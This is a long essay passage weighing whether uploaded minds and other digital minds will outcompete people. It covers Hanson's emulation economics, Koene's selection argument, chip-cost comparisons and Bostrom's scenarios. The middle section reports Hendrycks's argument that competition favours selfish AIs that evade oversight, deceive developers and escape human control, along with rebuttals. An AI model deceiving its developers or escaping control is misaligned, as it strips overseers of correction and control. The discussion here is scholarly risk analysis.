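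Hanson's reply is convincing for emulations who live for years and have to exercise judgement, but less so for the temporary copies that make up most of the population in his book. A copy that exists for an hour doesn't need a break, because its employer can replace it with a rested one, and it has no time to build useful relationships.

According to Hanson's round-up of reviews, the economist Tyler Cowen liked the book but cared less about its official topic than about its indirect uses, such as its commentary on the present world. His response does not challenge the wage argument, though it suggests that he did not read the book mainly as a forecast.

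Alexander's remaining objection was to Hanson's assumption that emulation would arrive before purpose-built AI of human ability. Hanson had informally asked AI experts how far their own fields had come in 20 years. They told him 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, so he concluded that human-level AI might be centuries off. Alexander complained that Hanson had set aside formal surveys of AI researchers, which gave much earlier dates, and had asked no neuroscientists when emulation would be possible. If purpose-built AI does come first, most of the book's detail about em society will no longer apply, but the wage argument still will. An employer can copy an AI as easily as an emulation, so wages would fall towards the running cost of whichever was cheaper.

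## The evolutionary argument for digital minds

Hanson's argument about wages depends on employers, lenders and a market. Koene makes a broader argument, which starts from natural selection and covers the whole future of the universe. He calls its conclusion the "Cosmic Dominance Theorem for Intelligent Species".

### Koene's dominance argument

The fullest version is Koene's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, which Eden, Moor and colleagues edited. Together with his shorter writings, it gives this argument:

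1. Selection happens everywhere and at every scale.
2. Environments change, and a mind and body that do well in one environment may do badly in another.
3. Over long enough times, the intelligences that can deliberately adapt to new conditions will influence more of space and time than any others.
4. A mind tied to one kind of body and one biosphere is less adaptable than a mind that can move between substrates.
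5. So substrate-independent minds will prevail.

Koene reaches the third step by imagining every kind of intelligence passing through the same long series of new environments, each of which eliminates some of them. Random mutation might eventually produce an intelligence that can live almost anywhere, but one that could redesign itself for each new environment would become that adaptable much sooner. He measures success only by the influence that intelligence exerts, so bacteria don't count as successful just because they are everywhere.

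For the fourth step, Koene's 2012 essay gives the example of Neil Armstrong, who never fully touched the Moon because he wore a suit full of Earth's air. People who leave Earth must take a replica of its biosphere with them, and the expanding Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable.

A theorem follows strictly from stated definitions and assumptions, but Koene doesn't define how to measure influence or adaptability, and several of his steps could be false. His 2011 abstract more accurately described a similar conclusion as "reasonable to expect". The third step is close to a truism, since whatever can live in more places will probably end up in more places. The fourth step is the controversial one, and the chapter supports it with little more than the assertion that substrate independence is "a foremost requirement" for this kind of flexibility.

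The argument is therefore conditional. Besides assuming that minds can run on other substrates at all, it has at least four hidden premises:

- Adaptable minds survive their own changes and still want to spread.
- Adaptability doesn't cost so much that specialists win in every environment.
- Tools and biotechnology can't make biological minds about as adaptable.
- Nobody stops the most adaptable minds from spreading.

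Koene raises a doubt about the first. Suzanne Gildert, a co-founder of Carboncopies, suggested that an intelligence can survive only within a few narrow ranges of design. A mind that could rewrite what it found rewarding might stop caring about anything, including its own survival. Koene replies that researchers could try each change to an emulation briefly and reverse it if necessary. This is sensible, but a short trial would miss a change that took years to do harm.

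The second premise is easier to defend. A mind that can redesign itself could become a specialist in any environment it entered, provided the redesign was quick and used few resources. A mind that can merely live in ten environments might lose to a local specialist in each.

Koene's own examples count against the third. He points out that clothes, houses and cars have allowed people to live all over the Earth. People in the Arctic and the Sahara have much the same bodies, so a species can adapt a great deal without changing its substrate. Space is far harsher, but a space station is also a kind of house. The more a station costs to build and supply, the greater the handicap of needing one.

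The fourth premise could fail if a world authority controlled which minds could multiply, a possibility Nick Bostrom considers in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004).

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to upload. Koene's chapter says that there is no universal purpose and that people's goals come from their drives and experience. Someone who doesn't care which minds influence most of the universe can accept the forecast and still decide not to upload.

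### Universal Darwinism and colliding asteroids

Universal Darwinism is the view that natural selection can explain much more than the evolution of living things. Richard Dawkins used the phrase as the title of a 1983 paper. In 1995 Daniel Dennett described natural selection as a substrate-neutral algorithm, meaning it works in any material where certain conditions hold. Songs and web browsers can evolve in this sense although they have no minds, so the substrate neutrality of selection is not evidence that minds are substrate-independent.

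The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions in 1970, and the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, use them as a minimal definition of natural selection:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Heredity:** offspring tend to resemble their parents.
- **Differing fitness:** some kinds of individual survive and reproduce more than others.

Koene goes further and claims that selection takes place in every event. In his example, a large porous asteroid collides with a small dense one, and the small one survives. The asteroids vary and one is better at surviving, but there is no heredity, because the survivor doesn't produce more small dense asteroids. The porous asteroid comes closer to having offspring, since it breaks into many pieces.

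The example shows sorting, like a sieve separating gravel by size. Sorting can change the proportions of what already exists, but it can't build anything new. Natural selection can build an eye because each generation inherits the improvements of the one before and adds to them.

Koene could drop the mistaken claim that selection is everywhere and keep most of his argument. His derivation relies on sorting, in which changing environments eliminate the minds that can't cope, and on engineering, in which the successful minds redesign themselves. He would still need successful minds to multiply, since a single adaptable mind won't influence much of the universe.

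Copied emulations would meet Lewontin's conditions. Emulations of different people would vary, a copy would resemble its original, and some would be copied more than others, for instance because they earned more. An equation that George Price published in 1970 shows why heredity matters. Let *z* be the value of some trait in an individual and *w* the number of successors that the individual leaves. From one generation to the next, the average of the trait changes by

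Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

The first term measures the extent to which individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. In the second term, Δ*z* is the difference in the trait between an individual and its successors, and E means the average over all individuals.

Suppose there are two emulations, a lawyer and a poet, and *z* is 1 for an emulation with legal training and 0 for one without. The lawyer leaves ten successors and the poet leaves one, an average of 5.5. The first term is 2.25 / 5.5, or about 0.41, and the share of lawyers rises from 0.5 to 0.91. If copying erased legal training, the second term would be −0.91, and the next generation would have no lawyers, however often people copied the original lawyer.

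A copy of an emulated lawyer would keep what the lawyer learned at law school, whereas children don't inherit their parents' training. Selection among emulations could therefore act on learned skills as well as inborn abilities. But perfect copying produces no new variation. Once copies of the best available lawyer had replaced the others, further improvement would depend on what those copies learned, on deliberate changes to them, or on scanning somebody better.

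### How quickly digital minds could outnumber people

Copying would also be fast, because a copy needs no childhood. Suppose there is one digital mind for every million people, and that digital minds double in number every year while the human population grows by 1%. The two populations are equal after *t* years, where

*t* = ln(1,000,000) / ln(2 / 1.01) ≈ 20.2

Starting with 8 billion people, the numbers would be:

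| Year | People | Digital minds | Digital share of all minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 billion | 8,000 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 8.8 billion | 8.2 million | 0.09% |
| 20 | 9.8 billion | 8.4 billion | 46% |
| 30 | 10.8 billion | 8.6 trillion | 99.9% |

The starting number matters little. Starting with only one digital mind for every billion people would delay equality by ten years. The growth rate matters much more. If the number of digital minds doubled every five years, they would not reach equality until year 107.

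The calculation assumes that nothing limits the growth, but emulations would soon run short of electricity. Koene estimates that each would need 10^18 FLOP/s. Frontier, which in 2022 became the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard test, draws about 20 million watts. The world generates roughly 3.5 trillion watts of electricity on average, enough to run about 175,000 emulations on machines like Frontier. If 8,000 emulations doubled every year, they would pass that number in the fifth year. By year 20, they would need about as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. Hardware would have to become vastly more efficient for the growth to continue, though other digital minds might need far less computing than emulations do.

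Somebody would also have to want the extra minds. If those minds had to pay their own running costs, copying would slow down as wages fell towards those costs. Copying would need permission too, from the emulation, the owner of the hardware or a government. A law that limited each emulation to one copy every ten years would greatly change the figures in the table.

Digital minds could outnumber people without displacing them. The table shows the number of people growing from beginning to end, and they could be richer as well. Digital minds would displace people only by taking something that people need.

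### The dispute over selection among AIs

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that Lewontin's conditions hold for AI systems. There will be many systems with different goals and abilities. New systems will resemble old ones, even when trained from scratch, because companies reuse designs, data and methods that worked before. And people will copy some systems more than others.

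Hendrycks concludes from this that the most influential AIs are likely to be selfish. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will sometimes do better, and other companies will imitate the rival. Competition also pushes companies to let AIs make decisions without a person checking them. As AIs take over designing their successors, people have less influence on what those successors are like.

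Hendrycks defines "selfish" behaviour very broadly, as behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, with or without any intention. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder for people to interpret. An AI can meet this definition without wanting power or caring about its own survival, and it could still be dangerous.

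Hendrycks adds that computers would give AIs an enormous advantage in speed. Microprocessors are at least a million times faster than neurons, so he suggests that an AI might do 11 days' thinking in a second. But one step in a processor does much less than one step of thought, so an emulation would have to perform a huge number of processor steps each second just to think as fast as a person.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and describe the differences using a framework from the philosopher Godfrey-Smith. In typical natural selection, small random changes pass from parents to offspring, and nobody chooses which offspring survive. AI developers copy ideas from competitors, make large changes at once and choose what to keep.

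Boudry and Friederich mainly compare AIs with domestic animals. Biologists usually count an animal as domesticated if people control its reproduction. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds have become meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or didn't let them mate. AI companies can likewise select for obedience. Boudry and Friederich claim that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, so domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have also bred fighting dogs, and an army might want lethal AIs.

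Hendrycks could reply that competition leaves the breeders little choice. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has often made technology safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. But passengers have an interest in choosing a safe airline because they would be on the plane if it crashed. A company that buys a ruthless AI may profit while other people bear the harm, so customers won't provide the same protection. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is also harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many uses and its designers understand little of how it works.

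Boudry and Friederich also discuss an AI that behaves well only because it knows what its developers are selecting for. They argue that an AI would need selfish aims before it had any reason to deceive its developers, so selection for deception can't explain where those aims came from. This is a good objection to the evolutionary explanation, but the aims could have another source, and Boudry and Friederich admit that a catastrophe would be just as bad if it had a different cause.

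Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AIs escaped human control and reproduced by themselves, as domestic animals do when they go feral, competition between them could produce the dangerous traits he describes. Even then, very intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether people will keep control of which systems get copied, and evidence from biology can't settle that.

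Human beings and their livestock make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich. Cattle and pigs have multiplied because people control their reproduction. Digital minds could multiply in the same way, and they might come to do nearly all the world's work while people continued to own them.

### What carries over to emulations

Boudry and Friederich's best point against Hendrycks is that selection by developers needn't create selfish machines. That is not much comfort about emulations, because an emulation of a person would already have human drives, including the desire to live. Emulations would also understand from the start what their employers were selecting for, and they might have good reason to hide their feelings about it.

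Domesticating emulations would mean deciding which emulated people could be copied and deleting those who disobeyed. If emulations have experiences, that would be a form of slavery. Letting them decide for themselves would make them "feral" in the technical sense, as human beings already are.

In some other respects, emulations would also be closer to animals than purpose-built AIs are:

| | Wild animals | Purpose-built AI | Emulations |
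|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls reproduction | The animals | Developers, unless the AI escapes | Employers or the emulations, depending on the law |
| Where variation comes from | Mutation and sex | Mostly deliberate design | Different people, and what each copy learns |
| How traits spread | From parent to offspring | Between systems and companies as well | Mostly from original to copy |
| Usual size of a change | Small | Often large | Small, until someone understands the brain better |

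An AI company can use a rival's method in its next model. But nobody yet knows how to transfer a skill between emulations, so a talent for languages would spread mainly when somebody copied the whole person, including her temper and political views. Selection among emulations might therefore change the population in ways no employer intended, even if every employer chose carefully.

But selection would have less variation to act on among emulations than among AIs. Hendrycks expects AIs to alter their own code hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Until researchers learned to modify an emulated brain safely, selection could act on little more than the differences between existing people and between what their copies had learned. It could produce a population of exceptionally capable workers very quickly, but further improvement would then slow.

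### Why biological minds might persist

Biological minds currently have a large advantage in energy use. A whole human body runs on about 100 watts, so an emulation on a machine like Frontier would use as much power as 200,000 human bodies. People in rich countries also use energy for heating, transport and farming, but even at 5,000 watts a person, the emulation would use 4,000 times as much. Power per emulation would have to halve 12 times to close that gap. Koene recommends neuromorphic chips, and since the brain uses so little power, closing the gap seems physically possible. The advantage may well last for decades, but Koene's argument covers billions of years.

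Biological minds might also become more adaptable. Hendrycks assumes that people can't change the architecture of their brains and are limited by the size of their skulls, but Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects "organic robots", meaning human beings, to edit their own genetic source code and make themselves superintelligent. If an edit takes a generation to show its full effects, an AI could go through a huge number of versions in the meantime. That delay would seriously handicap biological minds in a competition over the next century. It would matter less over a million years, because there would be time for tens of thousands of human generations, unless faster minds had already taken the available territory.

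Finally, the two kinds of mind might not want the same places. People need air, water and a narrow range of temperatures. Computers need power, materials and a way to get rid of heat, and they could find power and materials in space. The Earth receives only about half a billionth of the Sun's light. Digital minds could use the rest and leave the Earth to people, and Koene's theorem would still be true, since it concerns only the largest share of space and time.

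Living in separate niches would not protect people if digital minds wanted something on Earth. Many wild mammals declined because people wanted their land for farms, and a digital population might want that farmland for power stations.

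## Whether emulations could compete with purpose-built AI

Hanson's argument about wages and Koene's argument from selection both compare minds on computers with minds in brains. Copying, backups and faster hardware give an emulation an advantage over a person, but a purpose-built AI has the same advantages. The two arguments therefore support the forecast that digital minds will prevail, but not premise 6, that emulations can compete with purpose-built AI. Koene's advice depends on both.

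Sotala gives some reasons to expect the AIs to be ahead. AI designers can use any algorithm that works, while an emulation must use the brain's. In 2012 Sotala cited Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of at least 10^18 FLOP/s for an emulation, and estimates of 10^11 and 10^14 for running a mind by any method. By these figures, an emulation would need at least 10,000 times as much computing power. The figures were little more than guesses, but the reason for the gap is sound. Engineers can also leave boredom out of an AI, and add specialised parts for tasks that brains never evolved to do. One speculative example is a module that perceives computer code as directly as the visual cortex perceives objects. An upload might want one too, but somebody would have to work out how to connect it to a brain.

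### Koene's balance of intelligence

Koene worried that AI might surpass people, and in his 2012 chapter he offered uploading as the answer. In outline:

1. People build AI because they want machines that learn and adapt.
2. A general AI that can change in this way cannot also have a "friendly" goal that never changes.
3. So nobody can make such an AI permanently safe.
4. Human beings already live in a balance of intelligence with one another.
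5. By uploading, they could establish a new balance and not depend on a friendly AI.

The combination in step 2, which Koene calls an oxymoron, is not contradictory. A chess program can keep improving by learning from millions of games while its goal remains checkmate. If "adaptable" means that everything in the system can change, including its goals, step 2 is true by definition, but nobody has to build an AI that is adaptable in that sense.

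A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. Nobody can point to the part of a large neural network that contains its goals, so training meant to improve a skill may also change those goals. This is a serious practical difficulty. Koene also remarks that no one knows how to make an AI friendly, which is a better reason for worry than the supposed contradiction.

Uploads would learn and change too, and Koene even hopes they will modify their own reward functions. He can reply that he isn't relying on any upload to stay friendly, since the others would keep it in check. But the balance among human beings depends partly on limits that uploading removes. Nobody today can think several times as fast as other people or make a thousand copies of themselves. If one upload doubled her hardware every year and the rest doubled theirs every two years, after ten years she would have 1,024 times what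 she started with, and they would have 32 times.

The balance would also have to include purpose-built AIs, so it depends on premise 6, that uploads can match them. If AI was on course to arrive first, its developers would have to wait for uploading to catch up. That would take the kind of global cooperation that Koene considers unrealistic in proposals for friendly AI.

### Which would come first

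Hanson's scenario avoids this competition by assuming that emulations come first. In his 1994 essay, he expected investors to pay for uploads because, without AI, uploads would be productive workers. He added that having loyal human-level AIs could be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as oneself, so there would be hardly any point in working. In Klein's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson describes his book as an account of the world if emulation is the first cheap form of human-level AI.

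Hanson expected emulations to arrive before purpose-built AI mainly because copying a brain, like porting software, takes less understanding than designing a mind. But he was comparing emulation with writing an intelligent program by hand. Developers of large language models instead wrote a learning procedure, and training on huge amounts of text produced abilities that nobody had programmed or fully understood. Machine learning therefore has the advantage Hanson claimed for emulation, and it doesn't require scanning a brain.

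Hanson has continued to predict that AI will arrive very late. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, which dates from when GPT-3 was the familiar example of a language model, he gave a median date of about 2150. He was "pretty sure" it would not happen within thirty years, and thought emulations "a bit more likely" than language models to reach that point first. He had moved to Silicon Valley in 1983 because AI seemed close, and he concluded from his mistake that impressive demonstrations are a poor guide to how close it is. He preferred to track the share of the world's income that goes to AI, which was very small.

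That measure could also understate AI's role. If an AI does work for a few cents that a person would charge hundreds of dollars for, it can take over that work while its share of income stays small.

Epoch AI combines more than 40 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023, for GPT-4, to 150 in August 2025, for GPT-5. In mathematics, language-model systems went from a silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 to gold a year later. These results show that general ability is rising quickly, though they don't prove that a system could do a job for a year.

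Emulation is nowhere near competing with purpose-built AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, describes BAAIWorm as the most advanced model of a whole organism. It reproduces the basic movements of *C. elegans*, but its synapses can't change and it doesn't represent any individual worm. Nobody has a complete mouse connectome. Max Schons, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, guessed the late 2040s for a human brain, with an error of decades.

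AI might speed up the development of brain emulation, but purpose-built AI would then already exist. The memo considers a case in which AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all human mental work) appears tomorrow and takes over the research. Neurons grown in a dish would still need months to mature, and somebody would have to slice and scan a brain. The memo allows 3 to 12 months to find the rules by which neurons change, 2 to 4 months to test the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain, for a total of 7 to 20 months if nothing goes badly wrong. Whatever the exact figure, present evidence suggests that purpose-built AI is very likely to come first.

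### Hanson's case for a long coexistence

In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson argues that emulations could do well even if they arrived in a world full of capable software. Old technologies often survive for a long time when they have many different uses. Steel replaced wood in many structures, but builders still use wood, and people still walk although they have cars. Mental work is extremely varied, so human minds would probably keep many tasks, but they are stuck in biological hardware while computers keep improving. Emulations would run on the same hardware as other software, so Hanson expects them to win back jobs that people had lost to computers and to keep many of them.

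Hanson adds that brains are unusually well integrated, while programmers build software from separate modules, so it is quicker to write but decays faster. In the book, he gave his scenario at least a 5% chance of being a useful guide to the future. He has since raised this to 80%, and thinks the book would still be relevant if emulations earned only 10% of the world's income.

Even on the same chips, however, an emulation could cost far more to run than its rival, because it might need a thousand times as many. The point about modules fits software that people write line by line, but training adjusts a neural network as a whole. Hanson's forecast also assumes that no single team will suddenly invent AGI, and he regards the idea that one might as "pretty crazy". He may be right, but emulations could also lose to thousands of small improvements by many companies, if those came before emulations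 were affordable.

Hanson hasn't abandoned the scenario, and he presented *The Age of Em* at a Foresight Institute event in Puerto Rico in 2026, but his default forecast has changed. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he expects the population to fall and innovation to pause for several centuries, starting in about 40 years, and he sees only a slight chance of human-level AI before then. This is compatible with his 80%, because that estimate covers only the period after emulations become as cheap as the median worker. But a general pause in innovation wouldn't help emulations arrive before human-level AI, since it would delay brain science as well as AI.

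### What the same hardware could do

The 2026 memo has the most detailed cost comparison. Its author says they worked on it with a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, which also wrote most of the appendices. The main ratios are simple enough to check.

The memo's central estimate is that one emulation needs 20,000 H100s, a common type of AI chip. The earlier figure of $40,000 an hour comes from this estimate. One running copy of a frontier model, one of the most capable AI systems, uses 8 to 16 of the same chips, so the hardware for a single emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model.

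The central estimate of 20,000 chips is less certain. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, for a total of 1.6 petabytes, but the state of a brain's synapses takes up about 3.5 petabytes, according to an appendix. The chips are therefore enough only if engineers can discard more than half of that data by deleting the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work afterwards, and without the deletions an emulation would need more than 40,000 chips.

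One can also try a figure much kinder to emulation. In 1994 Hanson assumed that a brain model would need 10^15 bits of fast memory, which would fit on about 1,600 of these chips. The number of AI copies that could run in place of one emulation would then be:

| Chips for one emulation | If each AI copy needs 16 chips | If it needs 8 | If future models need 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 (Hanson's 1994 assumption) | 100 | 200 | 16 |
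| 10,000 (the memo's low estimate) | 625 | 1,250 | 100 |
| 20,000 (central) | 1,250 | 2,500 | 200 |
| 40,000 (high) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 400 |

The emulation loses in every cell, but a copy of a model is not equivalent to a human worker. According to the memo, an emulation could run at up to five times human speed. At five times, 1,250 copies would match its output if each did 0.4% of one person's work. This comparison makes sense only for tasks the model can do. If no AI could do a task, 1,250 copies would be as useless as one, and an emulation of somebody who could do it might be worth its $40,000 an hour. The ratio therefore rules out emulations as competitors only if few such tasks remain, and AI progress keeps reducing their number.

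The author also compares the cost of writing a 2,000-word document. A frontier model costs $10 to $30 per million tokens (pieces of words), so the document's 3,000 tokens cost 3 to 9 cents. Three hours of an emulation's time cost $120,000, or 1.3 to 4 million times as much. This comparison is probably too harsh on the emulation. Many models produce a good deal of hidden reasoning before they answer, and using twenty times as many tokens would raise the cost twentyfold. An emulation running at five times human speed would need only 36 minutes. With both corrections, the emulation still costs at least 13,000 times as much.

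A shortage of chips would be a problem even for an owner willing to pay the price. The memo forecasts that the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If all of them were used only for emulations, they could run 2,000.

Better chips would make both emulations and purpose-built AI cheaper to run, so they wouldn't close the gap between them. A faithful copy of a brain also keeps features that a designer could drop. Evolution had to work with slow chemical signals and a limited choice of learning methods, and much of the brain's activity serves purposes that abstract work doesn't require, such as controlling the body. Brains may do some things better than today's AI. For instance, a child learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. But if researchers discovered how children do this, they could build the method into an AI without copying the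 rest of the brain.

### What an emulation could offer that an AI could not

If emulations can't compete on price, they need work for which a cheaper AI isn't good enough, and the best candidate is work that requires human values. An emulation of a decent person would already care about other people, whereas developers have to train an AI to behave well and may not succeed. One could copy trusted people and have the copies supervise AI, or gradually enhance one of them into a superintelligence.

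The memo objects that small chemical changes can alter a person's character. Antidepressants affect how people process emotion, and a difference of one amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how they think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might be "effectively drunk or insane", and making a person far more intelligent would change them much more than any drug does. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would face circumstances that no human has faced. These are strong reasons not to assume that an emulation would be safe.

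The other reply is weaker. Language models have learned from human writing and already contain a rich model of human values, so researchers might not need an emulation to study those values. But an AI can describe what people value without caring about it, so an emulation might still make a better supervisor.

Other work has to come from a particular person. Readers may want the next novel by their favourite author, and a family may want its grandmother. While that person is alive, they are much cheaper than their emulation, and scanning would probably destroy their brain, so most emulations in this market would be of people who had died or were about to. Some customers would settle for an AI that imitated the person well, as the diary model might, and others would doubt that the emulation was really that person. This looks like the sort of niche in which wood and paper books survive. It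 could keep some emulations in business, but it seems unlikely to reach Hanson's 10% of world income.

The cost might also fall a lot if engineers could train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation (a process called distillation). Joe Carlsmith's central estimate in 2020 was that matching the brain's abilities would take 10^15 FLOP/s, a few hundred times less than the memo's figure for an emulation. About 15 H100s supply that much, so if computing were the only cost, the distilled mind would cost $30 an hour, which is less than a human professional and about the same as one copy of a frontier model.

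But Carlsmith estimated what it takes to match a brain's performance by any method, not what it takes to preserve a particular person. Imitating her next few seconds of behaviour might be fairly easy. To learn how her beliefs and habits develop over a year, the small network would need to train on a year of the full emulation's life, which would cost $350 million, or $70 million at five times human speed. If the emulation has experiences, somebody would also have to live through that year to produce the data. And a network trained only to match outputs is a simulation, so the cheaper version would have a weaker claim to be the person who uploaded.

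The memo's most favourable case for emulation is a worldwide halt to AI development, which would give emulation time to catch up. Existing AI systems would presumably keep running but stop improving. The memo puts the chance of this case at about 1%, by multiplying a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety by a 10% chance that governments could sustain a halt if they were. Both 10% figures are guesses.

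The halt would also have to last long enough for researchers to finish. If it lasts *L* years on average and is equally likely to collapse in any month, the chance that it survives for *T* years is e^(−*T*/*L*). If researchers already had AGI to help them and needed one year, an 80% chance of finishing would require a halt that lasts four and a half years on average. If the halt came before AGI and they needed twenty years, it would have to last about ninety years on average.

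Some researchers would rather speed up emulation. Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart discuss one such plan in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* The memo estimates that spending an extra $100 million before AGI would bring a human emulation forward by only about ten days.

Faster brain research might even widen the gap between emulations and purpose-built AI, because partial progress on emulation could help AI developers. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that a finished emulation would be very helpful, but warns that a project that solved between 5% and 95% of the problem would mostly give AI developers new ideas. A reply on LessWrong largely agrees, but makes an exception for some work on mapping the brain's connections, which its author expects to make AI safer. The warning is plausible, but neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, so the effect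 may be small.

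## What competition would select for and whether it could be restrained

Even if digital minds were certain to prevail, they might not be minds that anyone had reason to value. Emulations would meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, which would favour whatever led to more copies, whether or not it made anyone's life better. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two bad outcomes. In one, society is rich and ingenious but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, conscious minds remain but have no time to enjoy themselves.

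### Minds that outsource themselves

In Bostrom's scenario, people upload and make many copies of themselves. As neuroscience and AI advance, engineers learn to isolate the parts of an uploaded mind that do particular jobs and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which pressures everyone to adopt it. An upload stops doing her own arithmetic because a specialist firm does it more cheaply. Then she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to study her goals and run her life. Some uploads insist on doing everything themselves, as some people grow their own vegetables, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out.

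The argument has these premises:

1. Engineers can divide uploaded minds into modules that work separately.
2. Hired modules do most tasks more cheaply than a whole mind does them for itself.
3. Uploads that outsource more outcompete those that outsource less, until only modules remain.
4. The resulting network of modules has no experiences.
5. Nobody prevents this.

*The Age of Em* rejects premise 1 for the period it covers, because while people still understand brains poorly, they can make only a limited set of tweaks to an emulation and can't usefully reorganise it. But this only postpones the problem. Hanson wrote in 1994 that the era of uploads might end when people learned to merge copies or split off parts of minds, and that it was particularly hard to see beyond that point, which is roughly where Bostrom's scenario starts.

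Premise 2 is doubtful because outsourcing also takes work. A manager often does a small job herself because explaining it to somebody else would take longer, and an upload would have to explain a great deal to a module that managed her friendships. Bostrom accepts that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind might be the most efficient, but sees no good reason to be confident of this.

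The outcome is so bleak because of premise 4, which depends on unsettled questions about consciousness. A module taken from the visual part of a brain might have experiences of its own, and so might the whole network, if Block's nation of China could. Bostrom needs only the possibility that neither has experiences, because he is warning about a risk rather than predicting that it will happen.

### Whether selection would keep consciousness

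Employers and customers can observe what a mind does but not what it feels. Competition would therefore preserve experience only if experience were useful or came with something useful.

If consciousness does some job more efficiently than anything else can, such as combining information from many sources to handle an unfamiliar situation, competition would preserve it wherever that job was needed. The survival of conscious animals is some evidence that consciousness is useful, but evolution had only living cells to build with. Digital minds might do the same work without consciousness, much as aeroplanes fly without feathers. Competition would also preserve only as much consciousness as the work required, and a firm might need one conscious supervisor for every million unconscious modules. Since pain is useful too, the experiences that survived might not be pleasant.

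If consciousness instead accompanies any system with the right organisation, as Chalmers believes, it would require no extra resources, and every faithful copy of a conscious emulation would be conscious. But engineers trying to cut running costs could remove it by accident if they distilled an emulation into a smaller network, or replaced a slow part with a faster program that gives the same results. Such changes could alter the organisation that supports consciousness without altering the work, so no customer would complain. The systems wouldn't complain either, because they would still talk as the original person did.

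If consciousness depends on biology, ordinary digital minds would not be conscious, and competition would reduce consciousness by making biological minds rarer or pushing people to stop being biological. Chalmers thinks that people who want to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems will probably have to give up their biological core entirely. If he is right about that but wrong that consciousness depends on functional organisation, the people who did this would lose their experiences. Consciousness would survive in people who stayed biological, or in artificial living minds if anyone could make them cheaply enough.

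So competition reliably protects consciousness only if consciousness is the cheapest way to do something that competitors need. Nobody knows whether it is.

### Minds that never stop working

Bostrom's other scenario doesn't require consciousness to disappear. People enjoy jokes, games, music, friendship and a good deal else for their own sake. The tendencies behind these pleasures helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, or came with traits that did, but the same tendencies might not help in an economy of digital minds. The most successful minds might do nothing but repetitive work, improving some measure of output by a tiny fraction. The argument is short:

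1. Enjoyment takes time and resources.
2. Minds that spend them on work and copying instead will multiply faster.
3. If nobody intervenes, the faster-growing minds will eventually hold nearly everything.

An obvious objection to premise 2 is that enjoyable activities are often useful. Play teaches skills, and friends help one another. People may also write poems or dance partly to show off abilities that are hard to fake. Bostrom answers that future minds might have more efficient ways to prove their abilities. An employer who could test a copy for a week, or inspect its software, wouldn't need poetry as evidence of what it can do.

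How long the process in premise 3 takes depends on how much growth minds give up for enjoyment. Suppose one group of minds reinvests everything and its wealth grows by 10% a year, while another spends a tenth of that growth on having fun and grows by 9%. If they start with equal wealth, the fun-loving group holds 29% of the total after a century, 1% after five centuries and 0.01% after a thousand years. Its share falls even though its wealth grows more than 5,000-fold in the first century. The group would be in real danger of dying out only when there was nothing left to expand into and others could grow only by taking what it had.

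Shulman describes a harsher version, in which those who fall behind cannot pay for hardware. Owners could go out of business if they refused a software change that raised an emulation's output but might drive it mad or alter its values. The same pressure might continue in space, where colonisers who used nearly all their resources to reach the next star would outcompete those who stopped to make good use of the last one. Very little might then ever go towards lives worth living.

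### Hanson's emulations and their hard lives

Hanson expects selection to make the typical emulation glad to be alive, even when its life is hard or short. The few emulations who still agree to be copied when wages are very low would soon make up most of the population, so their values would become typical. Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme or pliable values, since copies of those people would be most likely to repay their loans.

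Hanson thinks selection also favours uploads who don't regard the deletion of a copy as a death, because they will be willing to make copies that will probably run out of money but might earn a great deal. He expects uploads to have few children, because a copy of an adult is almost always a better investment than a child.

Hanson argues that, in the long run, selection favours emulations whose choices bring the highest financial return to their whole line of copies. Those who copy themselves recklessly become numerous for a time and then lose out, so he doesn't think the winners will be as poor as possible. Leisure survives if it keeps a worker productive, but "frills" that don't pay for themselves disappear. Hanson and Bostrom therefore agree that competition would eliminate unprofitable pleasures, and they differ mainly over how many pleasures are profitable.

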